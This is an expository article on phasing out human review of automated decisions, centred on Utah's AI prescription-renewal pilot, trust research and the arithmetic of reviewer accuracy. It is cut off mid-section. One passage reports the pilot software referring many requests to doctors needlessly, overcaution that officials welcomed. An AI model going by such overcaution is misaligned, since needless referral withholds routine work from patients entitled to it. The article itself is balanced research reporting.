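# Gradually reducing human oversight of automated decisions, and what it does to trust

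## Human oversight of automated decisions and whose trust is at stake

Human oversight of automated decisions is any arrangement that lets people check, change or stop what an automated decision system does. Such a system is software that makes or proposes decisions about cases, or produces content for release, with limited human input. Welfare agencies use these systems to assess eligibility, banks to score borrowers, employers to sort applicants and newsrooms to write routine stories. Some use machine learning and others follow fixed rules. Organisations usually have people check a new system's output at first, then check less as good results accumulate. How fast they should cut back, and whether they should ever stop checking, depends partly on accuracy and cost. It also depends on who needs to trust the system before the checking ends and what happens to that trust afterwards.

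Utah has a written plan for gradually reducing physicians' review of automated prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state began letting patients renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York startup. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software then decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires licensed physicians to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone out. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

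Progress has been slow. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. None of the phases ends human review altogether, though review nearly ends for the 90 to 95% of renewals outside the monthly sample.

### What a reviewer can see and change

Under full review, a person checks every output before it takes effect. A Utah doctor who spots a drug interaction the system missed can stop the renewal at this stage, and the patient faces only a delay.

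In sampled review, a person checks a chosen share of outputs, or only those the software flags as doubtful. Doctronic's software has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician in every phase, so flagging is used alongside the other checks from the start. Flagging doesn't send a doctor the mistakes that the software makes confidently, so the threshold for flagging matters a lot. In the first five months the software passed 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. State officials, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

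With audit after the fact, outputs take effect at once and people examine some or all of them later. By then, the patient may already have swallowed the tablets. A reviewer can still ring the patient and get the software corrected, but it is too late to prevent the first mistake. If the audit covers only a sample, it is also better at estimating the error rate than at catching individual errors. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five are wrong. Doctors who check 50 at random have a 20–25% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Checking 100 raises that to about 40%. Over a year, checking 50 a month would give the company a rough error rate, but reviewers would miss about 95% of the bad renewals.

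With no review, the organisation learns of a mistake only when somebody outside notices it and complains.

Writers on automation often describe human oversight in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in. When people are out of the loop, nobody is placed to intervene in time. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the pilot still has "humans in the loop, doctors in the loop". That is true of the first phase. In the third, no doctor will approve ordinary renewals, and the monthly sample will come too late for a doctor to intervene. The state office, which receives monthly reports and can cancel the pilot, will still be on the loop for the programme as a whole. A company and its critics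 can therefore choose different descriptions of the same arrangement and both be accurate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats live supervision as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before harm occurs. But the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself improve the results. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the French data protection authority, sets a practical test: the person must be able to detect errors, depart from the system's output or interrupt it. Barot's example of failure is SCHUFA, a German company that scores borrowers. Bank employees formally decided on each loan, but by Barot's account they never contested the score, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the score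 itself as an automated decision. This is token oversight, in which a person may review every decision but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change the result, or never does so in practice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much research on automation starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain of the outcome and stands to lose by it. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust is needed only when there is uncertainty and risk, so a patient who could verify every renewal personally would not need to trust the software. Lee and See also observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. An organisation that withdraws its reviewers is asking for roughly the same substitution.

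Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. The model in *Trust Us* connects the two definitions. A person weighs their attitude toward the system against the perceived risk, then forms an intention to depend on it or not. So a patient whose opinion of the software stays the same might let it renew an allergy tablet but not a blood thinner, both of which are on Utah's list.

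A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be trusted. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output unchecked, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A patient in one of the Utah counties without a primary care provider could easily be in that position. This makes usage figures hard to interpret. Pavelle described repeat use of the renewal service as "off the charts", but these patients had chosen to enrol, and a doctor still checked every renewal at the time. Their return visits are evidence of reliance, but little evidence of what they think of the software or whether they would come back if a doctor no longer checked the renewals.

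Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Suppose the software handles 1,000 requests and gets 950 right. A doctor who expects about 50 mistakes has calibrated trust. One who expects five overtrusts the software and will probably check too little, while one who expects 300 distrusts it and will spend hours redoing good work. Lee and See give real cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

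Someone with an accurate opinion of the system can still be a poor checker. Suppose the calibrated doctor, knowing that 5% of the decisions are wrong, rejects 50 of the 1,000 at random. On average, two or three of those will be real mistakes and the other 47 or 48 will be good decisions, while 47 or 48 bad decisions go through. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and this doctor does both. A good checker can tell which outputs are wrong, and a survey question about trust does not measure that ability.

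Trustworthiness is also hard to measure. In the Utah pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors backed the renewal in 97% of cases. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody sought a second opinion on the approvals. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. High agreement may mean that the software is good, or that the doctors have started going along with it and checking less carefully, which is known as automation complacency.

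The method used to count agreement between an AI system and physicians could determine when physicians reduce their review. Nolla Health began a Utah pilot for acne prescriptions in October 2026. According to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), it must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events before moving to lighter review. The Doctronic agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. Under Nolla's threshold, Doctronic would fail if its agreement rate were counted as 91% but pass if it were counted as 97%.

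### Operators, affected people and the public

The operators who run a system or review its output see the most of it. In Utah these are mainly the reviewing doctors. Pharmacists are close to being operators too, because each renewal reaches them labeled as coming from an AI and they can send any renewal to a physician. Someone who reviews 1,000 decisions from software that is right 95% of the time will see about 50 mistakes and can learn where they cluster. Operators can therefore base their trust on the system's record, though they often don't. Barot describes a psychiatry experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, with or without a recommendation from software. The recommendations barely changed overall performance, and clinicians who saw wrong ones did worse than those who saw none.

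An affected person is someone the decision is about, or a reader of automated content, and sees few of the system's outputs. A patient who renews a single drug every 90 days gets about four decisions a year. That patient has an 81% chance of a year without mistakes if the software is right 95% of the time, and a 96% chance if it is right 99% of the time. The less accurate system makes five times as many errors, but most patients could not tell the two apart from their own experience, even if they could recognise a bad renewal.

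A patient's trust in an automated prescription may rest on the pharmacy, the state's permission or the belief that a doctor is checking. The EDPS warns that people do not always know that a decision about them was automated, and that when a human does oversee it, they may wrongly assume the operator will catch any mistake. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no clinician writes them. If a patient's trust rests on the reviewer, withdrawing the reviewer removes the basis for that trust, even when the software is as accurate as before.

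Most people will never use the service and know about it from the news. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* said Utah was letting AI renew certain prescriptions "without human oversight", although the pilot had begun with a doctor approving every renewal. In July the headline on Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described renewals "without a doctor". The trade press also made mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the initial check covered 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Many readers were in effect judging a later phase that had not begun. Keeping doctors in the process can do little to reassure people who believe doctors have already been removed from it.

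Some distrust has little to do with accuracy. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They thought it was unsafe, and they also objected that they had heard about it only after it went live. Officials declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That addresses the safety concern, at least for the first phase, but not the complaint about consultation. Nolla met with the board before its own launch, and a physician the board chose now oversees its prescription reviews.

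A finding about one of these groups is therefore weak evidence about the others. The psychiatry experiment measured what clinicians did with advice. It did not test whether patients would accept a treatment they knew software had chosen. An opinion poll mostly records the views of people who have never seen an output, and it cannot show whether reviewers are checking properly. Even the evidence on operators is limited, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

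### Four views on when the reviewer should go

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argued in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that review should shrink as evidence of reliability grows, because rechecking good decisions takes doctors away from sicker patients. He cited more than 10,000 test cases before launch and asked whether dermatologists should spend their time on basic acne or on melanoma.

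Others would keep people visibly in charge until patients and the public trust the system, even if its error rate already looks good. They fear that withdrawing oversight early would make that trust harder to build later.

Others want some human roles kept permanently. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues that AI should not practise medicine on its own, partly because he thinks the software cannot meet the standard. Better software might remove that objection. A stricter view holds that certain roles belong to people whatever the error rate.

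The remaining view is that oversight should be withdrawn in stages, from full review towards none, and that each step must be tied to evidence of reliability and be reversible. Utah's pilot has stages, and officials can modify or cancel it, but the agreement describes only forward movement from one phase to the next. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Under a reversible plan, a bad month in the third phase would return doctors to checking every renewal before it went to the pharmacy.

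## The case for withdrawing human review as systems become reliable

Organisations keep reviewers to catch a system's mistakes. As the system improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch, but the reviewers still make their own. Supporters of withdrawal argue that at some level of reliability, reviewers will introduce more errors than they correct, and that full review should end by that point.

Advocates of withdrawing review also argue that people who check a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking properly. The checking still raises fees or taxes, or lengthens the wait, for patients, claimants and customers. A nominal check can also hide who is responsible for the system. When a clerk signs every decision, an agency can point to the signature instead of explaining why it bought the software. On this view, full review of a very reliable system isn't the cautious option, and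 anyone who wants to keep it should have to show that it works.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system is right with probability r, and a reviewer checks every output and has the last word. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share h of the right ones. Per case, review gains c(1 − r) in accuracy and loses h·r, so it helps only if

c(1 − r) > h·r

A hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and spoiling 3% of the right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer fixes 40 of its 100 mistakes and spoils 27 of its 900 right outputs, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. If the system improves to 99% and the reviewer's correction and error rates stay the same, the reviewer fixes 4 of its 10 mistakes but spoils about 30 of its 990 right outputs, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 96.4%.

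This condition is equivalent to r < c/(c + h), so this reviewer's break-even point is 93%. That point depends only on the ratio of c to h. If the reviewer checked half the cases and approved the rest unchecked, the effect of review, good or bad, would halve, but the break-even point would stay the same.

So far every mistake has counted equally, but in practice mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A Utah doctor who misses a dangerous drug interaction may harm the patient far more than one who needlessly holds up a renewal, which causes a delay or a blood test. Suppose a missed error does K times as much harm as a needless change. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is then worth having if K·c(1 − r) is greater than h·r. For the system that is right 99% of the time, the 4 fixes outweigh the 30 needless changes once K passes about 7.4.

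| System is right | Mistakes in 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy after review | Review pays if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% | 7.4 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.4 | 30 | 96.9% | 75 |

A high K can therefore justify reviewing a very reliable system, but only if the needless changes really are minor. A doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one has made a new error, which may be as bad as the ones the review was meant to catch.

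Organisations seldom know their c and h. If the second doctor in the Utah pilot was always right, the agreement rates of 91% and 97% mean that the first doctor correctly stopped about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals and wrongly stopped about 60. Those stops would be worthwhile for any K above 2, but c is unknown because nobody rechecked the approvals. The calculation also covers only accuracy. An organisation might keep a reviewer because people use a system more readily when a human is involved, even if the human makes it less accurate.

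### What happens when people have the last word

Testing the argument requires measuring how well people perform alone, how well the system performs alone, and how well they perform together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's input, which is close to full review.

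They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and software did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, an organisation would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task matters more for withdrawing review than the average does. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 where the AI was better. A system reliable enough for someone to propose ending review will often belong to the second group.

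Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The software was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. The software was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the software's 27 mistakes in every 100 photographs, so c was at least 63%. In every 100 hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 of the software's 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Because r was the same in both tasks, nobody could have used it to decide whether to keep the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differed because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule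 the software.

This is the best evidence on the supporters' side, but it has gaps. Results varied widely between experiments. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. Most experiments measured overall accuracy, which amounts to setting K at 1. The losses occurred in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. The finding therefore applies better to decisions such as loan approvals than to creative work such as editing a story.

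Human review can make a highly reliable system's decisions worse, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper about reliable decision aids by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey. The article calls this effect *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. In one of its examples, the diagnosis of lung cancer from CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. Radiologists who worked with the AI improved but were still less accurate than the AI alone. In-Mind's main explanation is that the person legally responsible for a decision feels a need to contribute to it. People also underestimate accurate systems even after seeing the statistics, and accept advice from a human that they would reject from a machine.

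Laboratory work suggests that this gets worse as systems improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, helped by an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved their performance. Relative to the best possible use of each aid, however, participants did well with the 60% aid, because it was best ignored, but wasted much of the help from the 96% aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, also found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. If these results hold outside the laboratory, h does not shrink towards zero as r rises, which is a condition the case for withdrawal depends on.

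### Why reviewers stop looking

Research on automation complacency suggests that c falls as the system improves, whereas the worked example kept it at 40%. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plant operators, but two further points in the paper also apply to decisions about people. Organisations hand a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, so the person cannot retrace each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Someone who only monitors also loses practice, which leaves them least prepared in the rare case when they have to take over.

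Parasuraman and Manzey reported in a 2010 review that researchers had found complacency in experts as well as novices, and that training had done little to remove it. Complacency was worse when people had other tasks to attend to. People watched a system more closely when it failed often. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory control task. All of the aids improved performance and reduced workload, but participants who had used the most automated one had trouble when they went back to doing the job by hand. The experiments also found signs of complacency.

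A recent nursing experiment shows how little protection a reviewer can offer. Participants used AI predictions to help judge whether patients were heading for an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reported that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%. When the prediction was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even if the screen also showed patient data that contradicted it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* puts the sample at 450 nursing students, and experienced nurses might do better. The researchers concluded that designers should build teams of people and software that can cope when the software fails. A supporter of withdrawal could cite the same result as grounds for dropping the reviewer, but the bad predictions would then take effect with nobody checking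 them.

This research is in some tension with the evidence that people interfere too much. A fully complacent reviewer accepts every decision, so c and h are both zero and the review doesn't change accuracy. It wastes money but doesn't make the outputs worse. Supporters of withdrawing review who say that reviewers both spoil good decisions and rubber-stamp them need to explain how both can be true.

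Blind acceptance of algorithms and reluctance to follow them tend to appear in different jobs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe that researchers have mostly found blind acceptance in cockpits, control rooms and diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. They have mostly found reluctance in forecasts of things like sales or students' grades, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. One reviewer can also do both, like the doctor who rejects 5% of decisions at random.

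### Time and responsibility

Even when a reviewer never spoils a good output, each mistake fixed takes more review time as mistakes get rarer. If each review takes five minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours. If reviewers fix 40% of the mistakes, that is about two hours per mistake fixed when the system is right 90% of the time, 21 hours at 99%, and more than 200 at 99.9%. Much of this burden falls on the people affected by the decisions, and the delay itself harms some of them, such as a patient whose tablets run out while a renewal sits in a queue. Newsrooms that publish thousands of automated stories make a similar argument based on scale.

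The strength of the argument depends on what the organisation does with the hours it saves. Zaid Fadul's point about acne and melanoma holds if the dermatologists see more melanoma patients, but sicker patients gain nothing if the company cuts the dermatologists' hours instead.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) states the complaint about responsibility most fully. It examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The bank employees who never contested SCHUFA's scores showed how easy that rule is to satisfy on paper. Green concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies also do harm because they give "a false sense of security".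 Agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend, and vendors and managers avoid answering for the results, sometimes by letting the reviewer take the blame.

Supporters of withdrawal can use the first half of Green's argument but not the second. Green rejects dropping human oversight and leaving governments to rely on the software. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human check it proposes works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Green also uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment of each decision, so the criticism does not cover audits after the fact. If a check on individual decisions turned out to be useless, Green would scrutinise the purchase more closely, while many supporters of withdrawal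 would just remove the check.

### How good the system has to be

Some academics draw on the complacency research to argue that, in high-stakes or safety-critical work, an organisation should generally hand over a decision only when the system is significantly better than a proficient human. Users stay alert when a tool fails often, and they are hardly needed when it is nearly perfect. The danger lies between these extremes, where a system is right often enough that reviewers stop paying attention but still wrong often enough to matter. On this view, matching a proficient human is not enough, because reviewers will already have stopped paying attention by the time the system is that good.

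The condition can apply to part of a decision. At a border, a machine might verify passports unsupervised while officers concentrate on customs checks. The academics allow some exceptions for weaker tools, such as software that can find patterns in more records than a person could read, but the person then has to stay fully involved in the decision. Their case for withdrawal is stricter than Fadul's. It is also awkward for anyone who plans to cut review gradually, because an organisation that improves its system under full review may spend a long time in the range where reviewers are least dependable.

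A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 could serve as evidence that some systems now meet the condition. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, started from a patient's first complaint and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests also had a lower estimated cost.

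The gap is large, but the physicians were generalists working alone on simulated cases. Hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* noted that Microsoft included neither. The study also compared AI with doctors and did not test doctors reviewing AI, so it gives a value for r but none for c or h. A generalist who would not have thought of a rare disease might still notice that the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit a laboratory result, or might reject a correct diagnosis because it looked strange. At 83.2%, review would raise accuracy if doctors were about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a correct one to a wrong one.

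The system was also wrong in about 51 of the 304 hard cases. That is far better than the generalists did, but it is still a lot of wrong diagnoses to act on without a check.

The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people demand near perfection from machines but tolerate enormous risks from each other, and so keep choosing a human who does the job worse. His argument suggests that machines should be judged by how they compare with people. In studies he cites, patients preferred a human provider even when told that the machine was more effective. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona's governor shut down the programme. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year and led to no comparable response.

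The Arizona totals can't be compared fairly because human drivers covered far more miles. Woods also cites Tesla's figures of one crash for every 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features switched on, compared with a national average of one for every 492,000 miles. But a driver has to supervise those features, so the lower crash rate, if real, is little evidence of how safe they would be without human oversight.

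Woods acknowledges that people sometimes rely on machines too much, and that some patients may reasonably value a doctor's warmth and respect. The second concession matters because a patient who picks a slightly less accurate doctor may have misjudged the odds, or may want something from medicine besides accuracy. Woods's argument is most persuasive when the patient would choose the machine if they understood its record.

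### When reviewers do catch the errors

Some reviewers do intervene in the right places. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff then decide whether to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the tool scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, making some of the scores staff saw wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

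This was a real workplace with real consequences, unlike most of the experiments. However, the errors were often mild, and staff had a big advantage over many reviewers because they had heard the call, which gave them information the software lacked. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs is much less likely to notice its errors.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* went further in its summary of the study. After staff began using the tool, a larger share of investigated cases led to services for the family, and the summary took this as proof that staff with the tool did better than either staff alone or full automation. The before-and-after comparison supports the claim about staff alone, but it can't support the one about full automation because the county never let the tool decide by itself. A case against withdrawing human review depends on the comparison with full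 automation.

Defenders of review also point out that averages can hide rare but severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues raise this objection to their own main result, noting that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate overall. Data on security screening show that this argument, the argument from K, can support either side.

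*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* reports how inspectors and contraband-detection software judged 33,819 images, with an expert deciding who was right. The software was right on 84% of them and the inspectors on 94%. If the inspectors had the last word, they would correct 91% of the software's mistakes and overturn under 6% of its right answers, so review would clearly improve accuracy. But nearly all of the corrected mistakes are false alarms. The software missed contraband in 339 images and the inspectors in 840. If one missed item is worse than about seven or eight needless rejections, the software would do better alone than with an inspector who can overrule it.

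Rejecting everything that either the inspector or the software wanted to reject would miss less contraband than both other approaches. The checkpoint would miss none of the contraband in the expert's count, but it would make 745 more needless rejections than the software alone. These figures somewhat overstate the inspectors' performance, because the count leaves out contraband that everyone missed. Inspectors who saw the software's verdict first might also start deferring to it. Even so, the decisions a reviewer is allowed to overrule can matter as much as having a reviewer at all.

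An average can also mix easy cases with hard ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are routine and the system is right on 99.9% of them, while the other 100 are unusual and it is right on 91%. Its overall accuracy is 99%. A reviewer who corrects 40% of mistakes (c) and spoils 3% of good outputs (h) would do more harm than good by checking every case. If the same reviewer checked only the unusual cases, they would fix between three and four mistakes and spoil between two and three good outputs, which is a small net gain for a tenth of the work. This depends on identifying the unusual cases before anyone knows the right answers.

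The remaining reply is that better-designed review would raise c. In-Mind suggests that software should show its confidence in simple terms such as low, medium or high, tell people which kinds of cases it handles badly, and ask for help only where a person is likely to do better. These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Only three of their experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. Those came out slightly ahead, but there were far too few results to rule out chance.

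An organisation that redesigns its review can test whether the change worked by planting outputs it knows to be right or wrong among the real ones, keeping them from taking effect, and counting how many of each the reviewers change. This measures c and h directly. It may also keep reviewers more alert, since they would have errors to find.

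## The case for keeping a visible human until trust is established

Planting errors among real outputs shows an organisation how well its reviewers check. It can't show how patients or claimants would react if the reviewers left. Some people who accept that review adds little accuracy would still keep it for a while, because they think the public needs to see a human in charge before it will depend on an unfamiliar system. Their argument has four premises:

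1. People trust an unfamiliar automated system more when a person is visibly involved.
2. That person's presence carries them through the period in which they learn what the system can do.
3. Without it, early errors or general unease harden into distrust.
4. Later reliability then fails to win people back.

If all four premises hold, an organisation that drops its reviewers as soon as the error rate looks good may save some salaries but lose its users for years. Several experiments have tested the first premise directly, with mixed results. The evidence for the second is mostly indirect. The other two concern how long distrust lasts, and testing them requires a different kind of experiment.

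The argument doesn't require the reviewer to catch anything. It can even survive evidence that reviewers make accurate systems slightly worse, provided that enough extra people use the system because a reviewer is there. Suppose a share u of people use a system that is right with probability a, and everyone else falls back on something that is right with probability b. Overall accuracy is then b + u(a − b). If the subscript 0 stands for the system alone and 1 for the system with a reviewer, keeping the reviewer produces more right outcomes when

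u₁(a₁ − b) > u₀(a₀ − b)

The hypothetical reviewer who cut a system's accuracy from 99% to 96.4% has to increase its use enough to make up for the lost accuracy. If people who refuse the system see a doctor who is right 90% of the time, use has to rise by about 41%, say from 50 people in 100 to just over 70. If their alternative is right only 70% of the time, a rise of about 10% is enough. The argument is therefore strongest where people who refuse the system have poor alternatives, as in the Utah counties without a primary care provider.

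### Giddens on access points

The sociologist Anthony Giddens supplied much of the theory behind the first premise in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He argued that modern life depends on "abstract systems", such as money, medicine and aviation, which few users can check for themselves. People mostly trust these systems without knowing anyone who runs them. But they do meet a system's representatives at what Giddens called access points, such as a dentist's chair or an aircraft cabin, and those meetings strongly influence how they feel about the whole system. Giddens thought an air crew's calm manner probably reassures passengers as much as any statistics on air safety.

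Access points can also damage trust. Giddens expected bad experiences at them to make people cynical, or to drive them away from the system if they could manage without it.

A clinic that replaces a doctor with a chatbot takes away a person patients can deal with just as it introduces a new system. If the doctor stays, patients can rely on a relationship they already have. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes how clinicians can reassure sceptical patients by showing that they trust the software themselves. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review from December 2025, reports three studies in which patients were more likely to trust an AI system that their clinical team endorsed.

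The theory gives less support to the idea that the human can later be removed. Airlines kept cabin crew after passengers got used to flying. Giddens's access points are a lasting part of the systems they serve, and nothing in his account implies that trust built at an access point will survive its closure. The air crew example also differs from that of a reviewing doctor, who both reassures patients and checks decisions, because cabin crew reassure passengers without flying the plane, as passengers know.

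### Actual and apparent involvement

A person can appear to be involved in a decision without having any influence over it. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) separate whether a human appears to be involved from whether one actually is, which gives four combinations.

| | A human can influence the decision | No human can influence the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
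| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Skeuomorphic humanity includes chatbots that pass for people, and real people with no power, such as a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only repeat that the rules allow no exceptions. Faux automation is the reverse, as when Expensify, an app for expense reports, appeared to read receipts with software while paid workers transcribed some of them.

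Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a human as in the loop only if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases. A reviewer who signs everything is therefore an example of skeuomorphic humanity. An arrangement can also change category without looking different. If a doctor's name stayed on every prescription after the doctor began checking only a monthly sample, most of those prescriptions would move from manifest to skeuomorphic humanity.

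They suggest that the appearance of human involvement can ease the move to full automation, and that this can justify keeping it up in the short to medium term, though not forever. They compare it to design features that help people adjust to new technology. They retell a story, which they admit may be apocryphal, that cake mix sold badly until the manufacturer had home bakers add their own eggs. The law sometimes protects appearances too. American judges must step aside from a case if they appear partial, because the appearance alone could damage faith in the courts.

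They cite one paper, on trust in digital assistants, to support the claim about easing the transition, so the claim is better read as a reasonable suggestion than as a finding. They do not say how long the medium term lasts or what should end it. They also identify a harm to the public as a whole. When people can't tell whether a human is deciding, they can't debate whether they want full automation, so a concealed transition leaves them out of the decision.

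The four-premise argument doesn't depend on concealing anything, because a reviewer with real authority is just as visible as one without it. Whether either kind of reviewer makes people trust the system more is an empirical question.

### Does a visible human raise trust?

In an experiment in Japan, Aoki (2021) told people about an AI system that helps to write care plans for users of nursing care, and assured some of them that humans were still in the decision loop. According to the review by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, that assurance increased the proportion who trusted an AI-assisted plan more than one made without AI. Explaining why the government wanted the software made little difference. The experiment measured initial trust, before people have any experience of a system, so it is relevant to the case for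 keeping a visible human at that stage.

Two American studies from 2026 show how much people value a clinician compared with other kinds of assurance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose six times between two versions of the visit, whose details varied at random.

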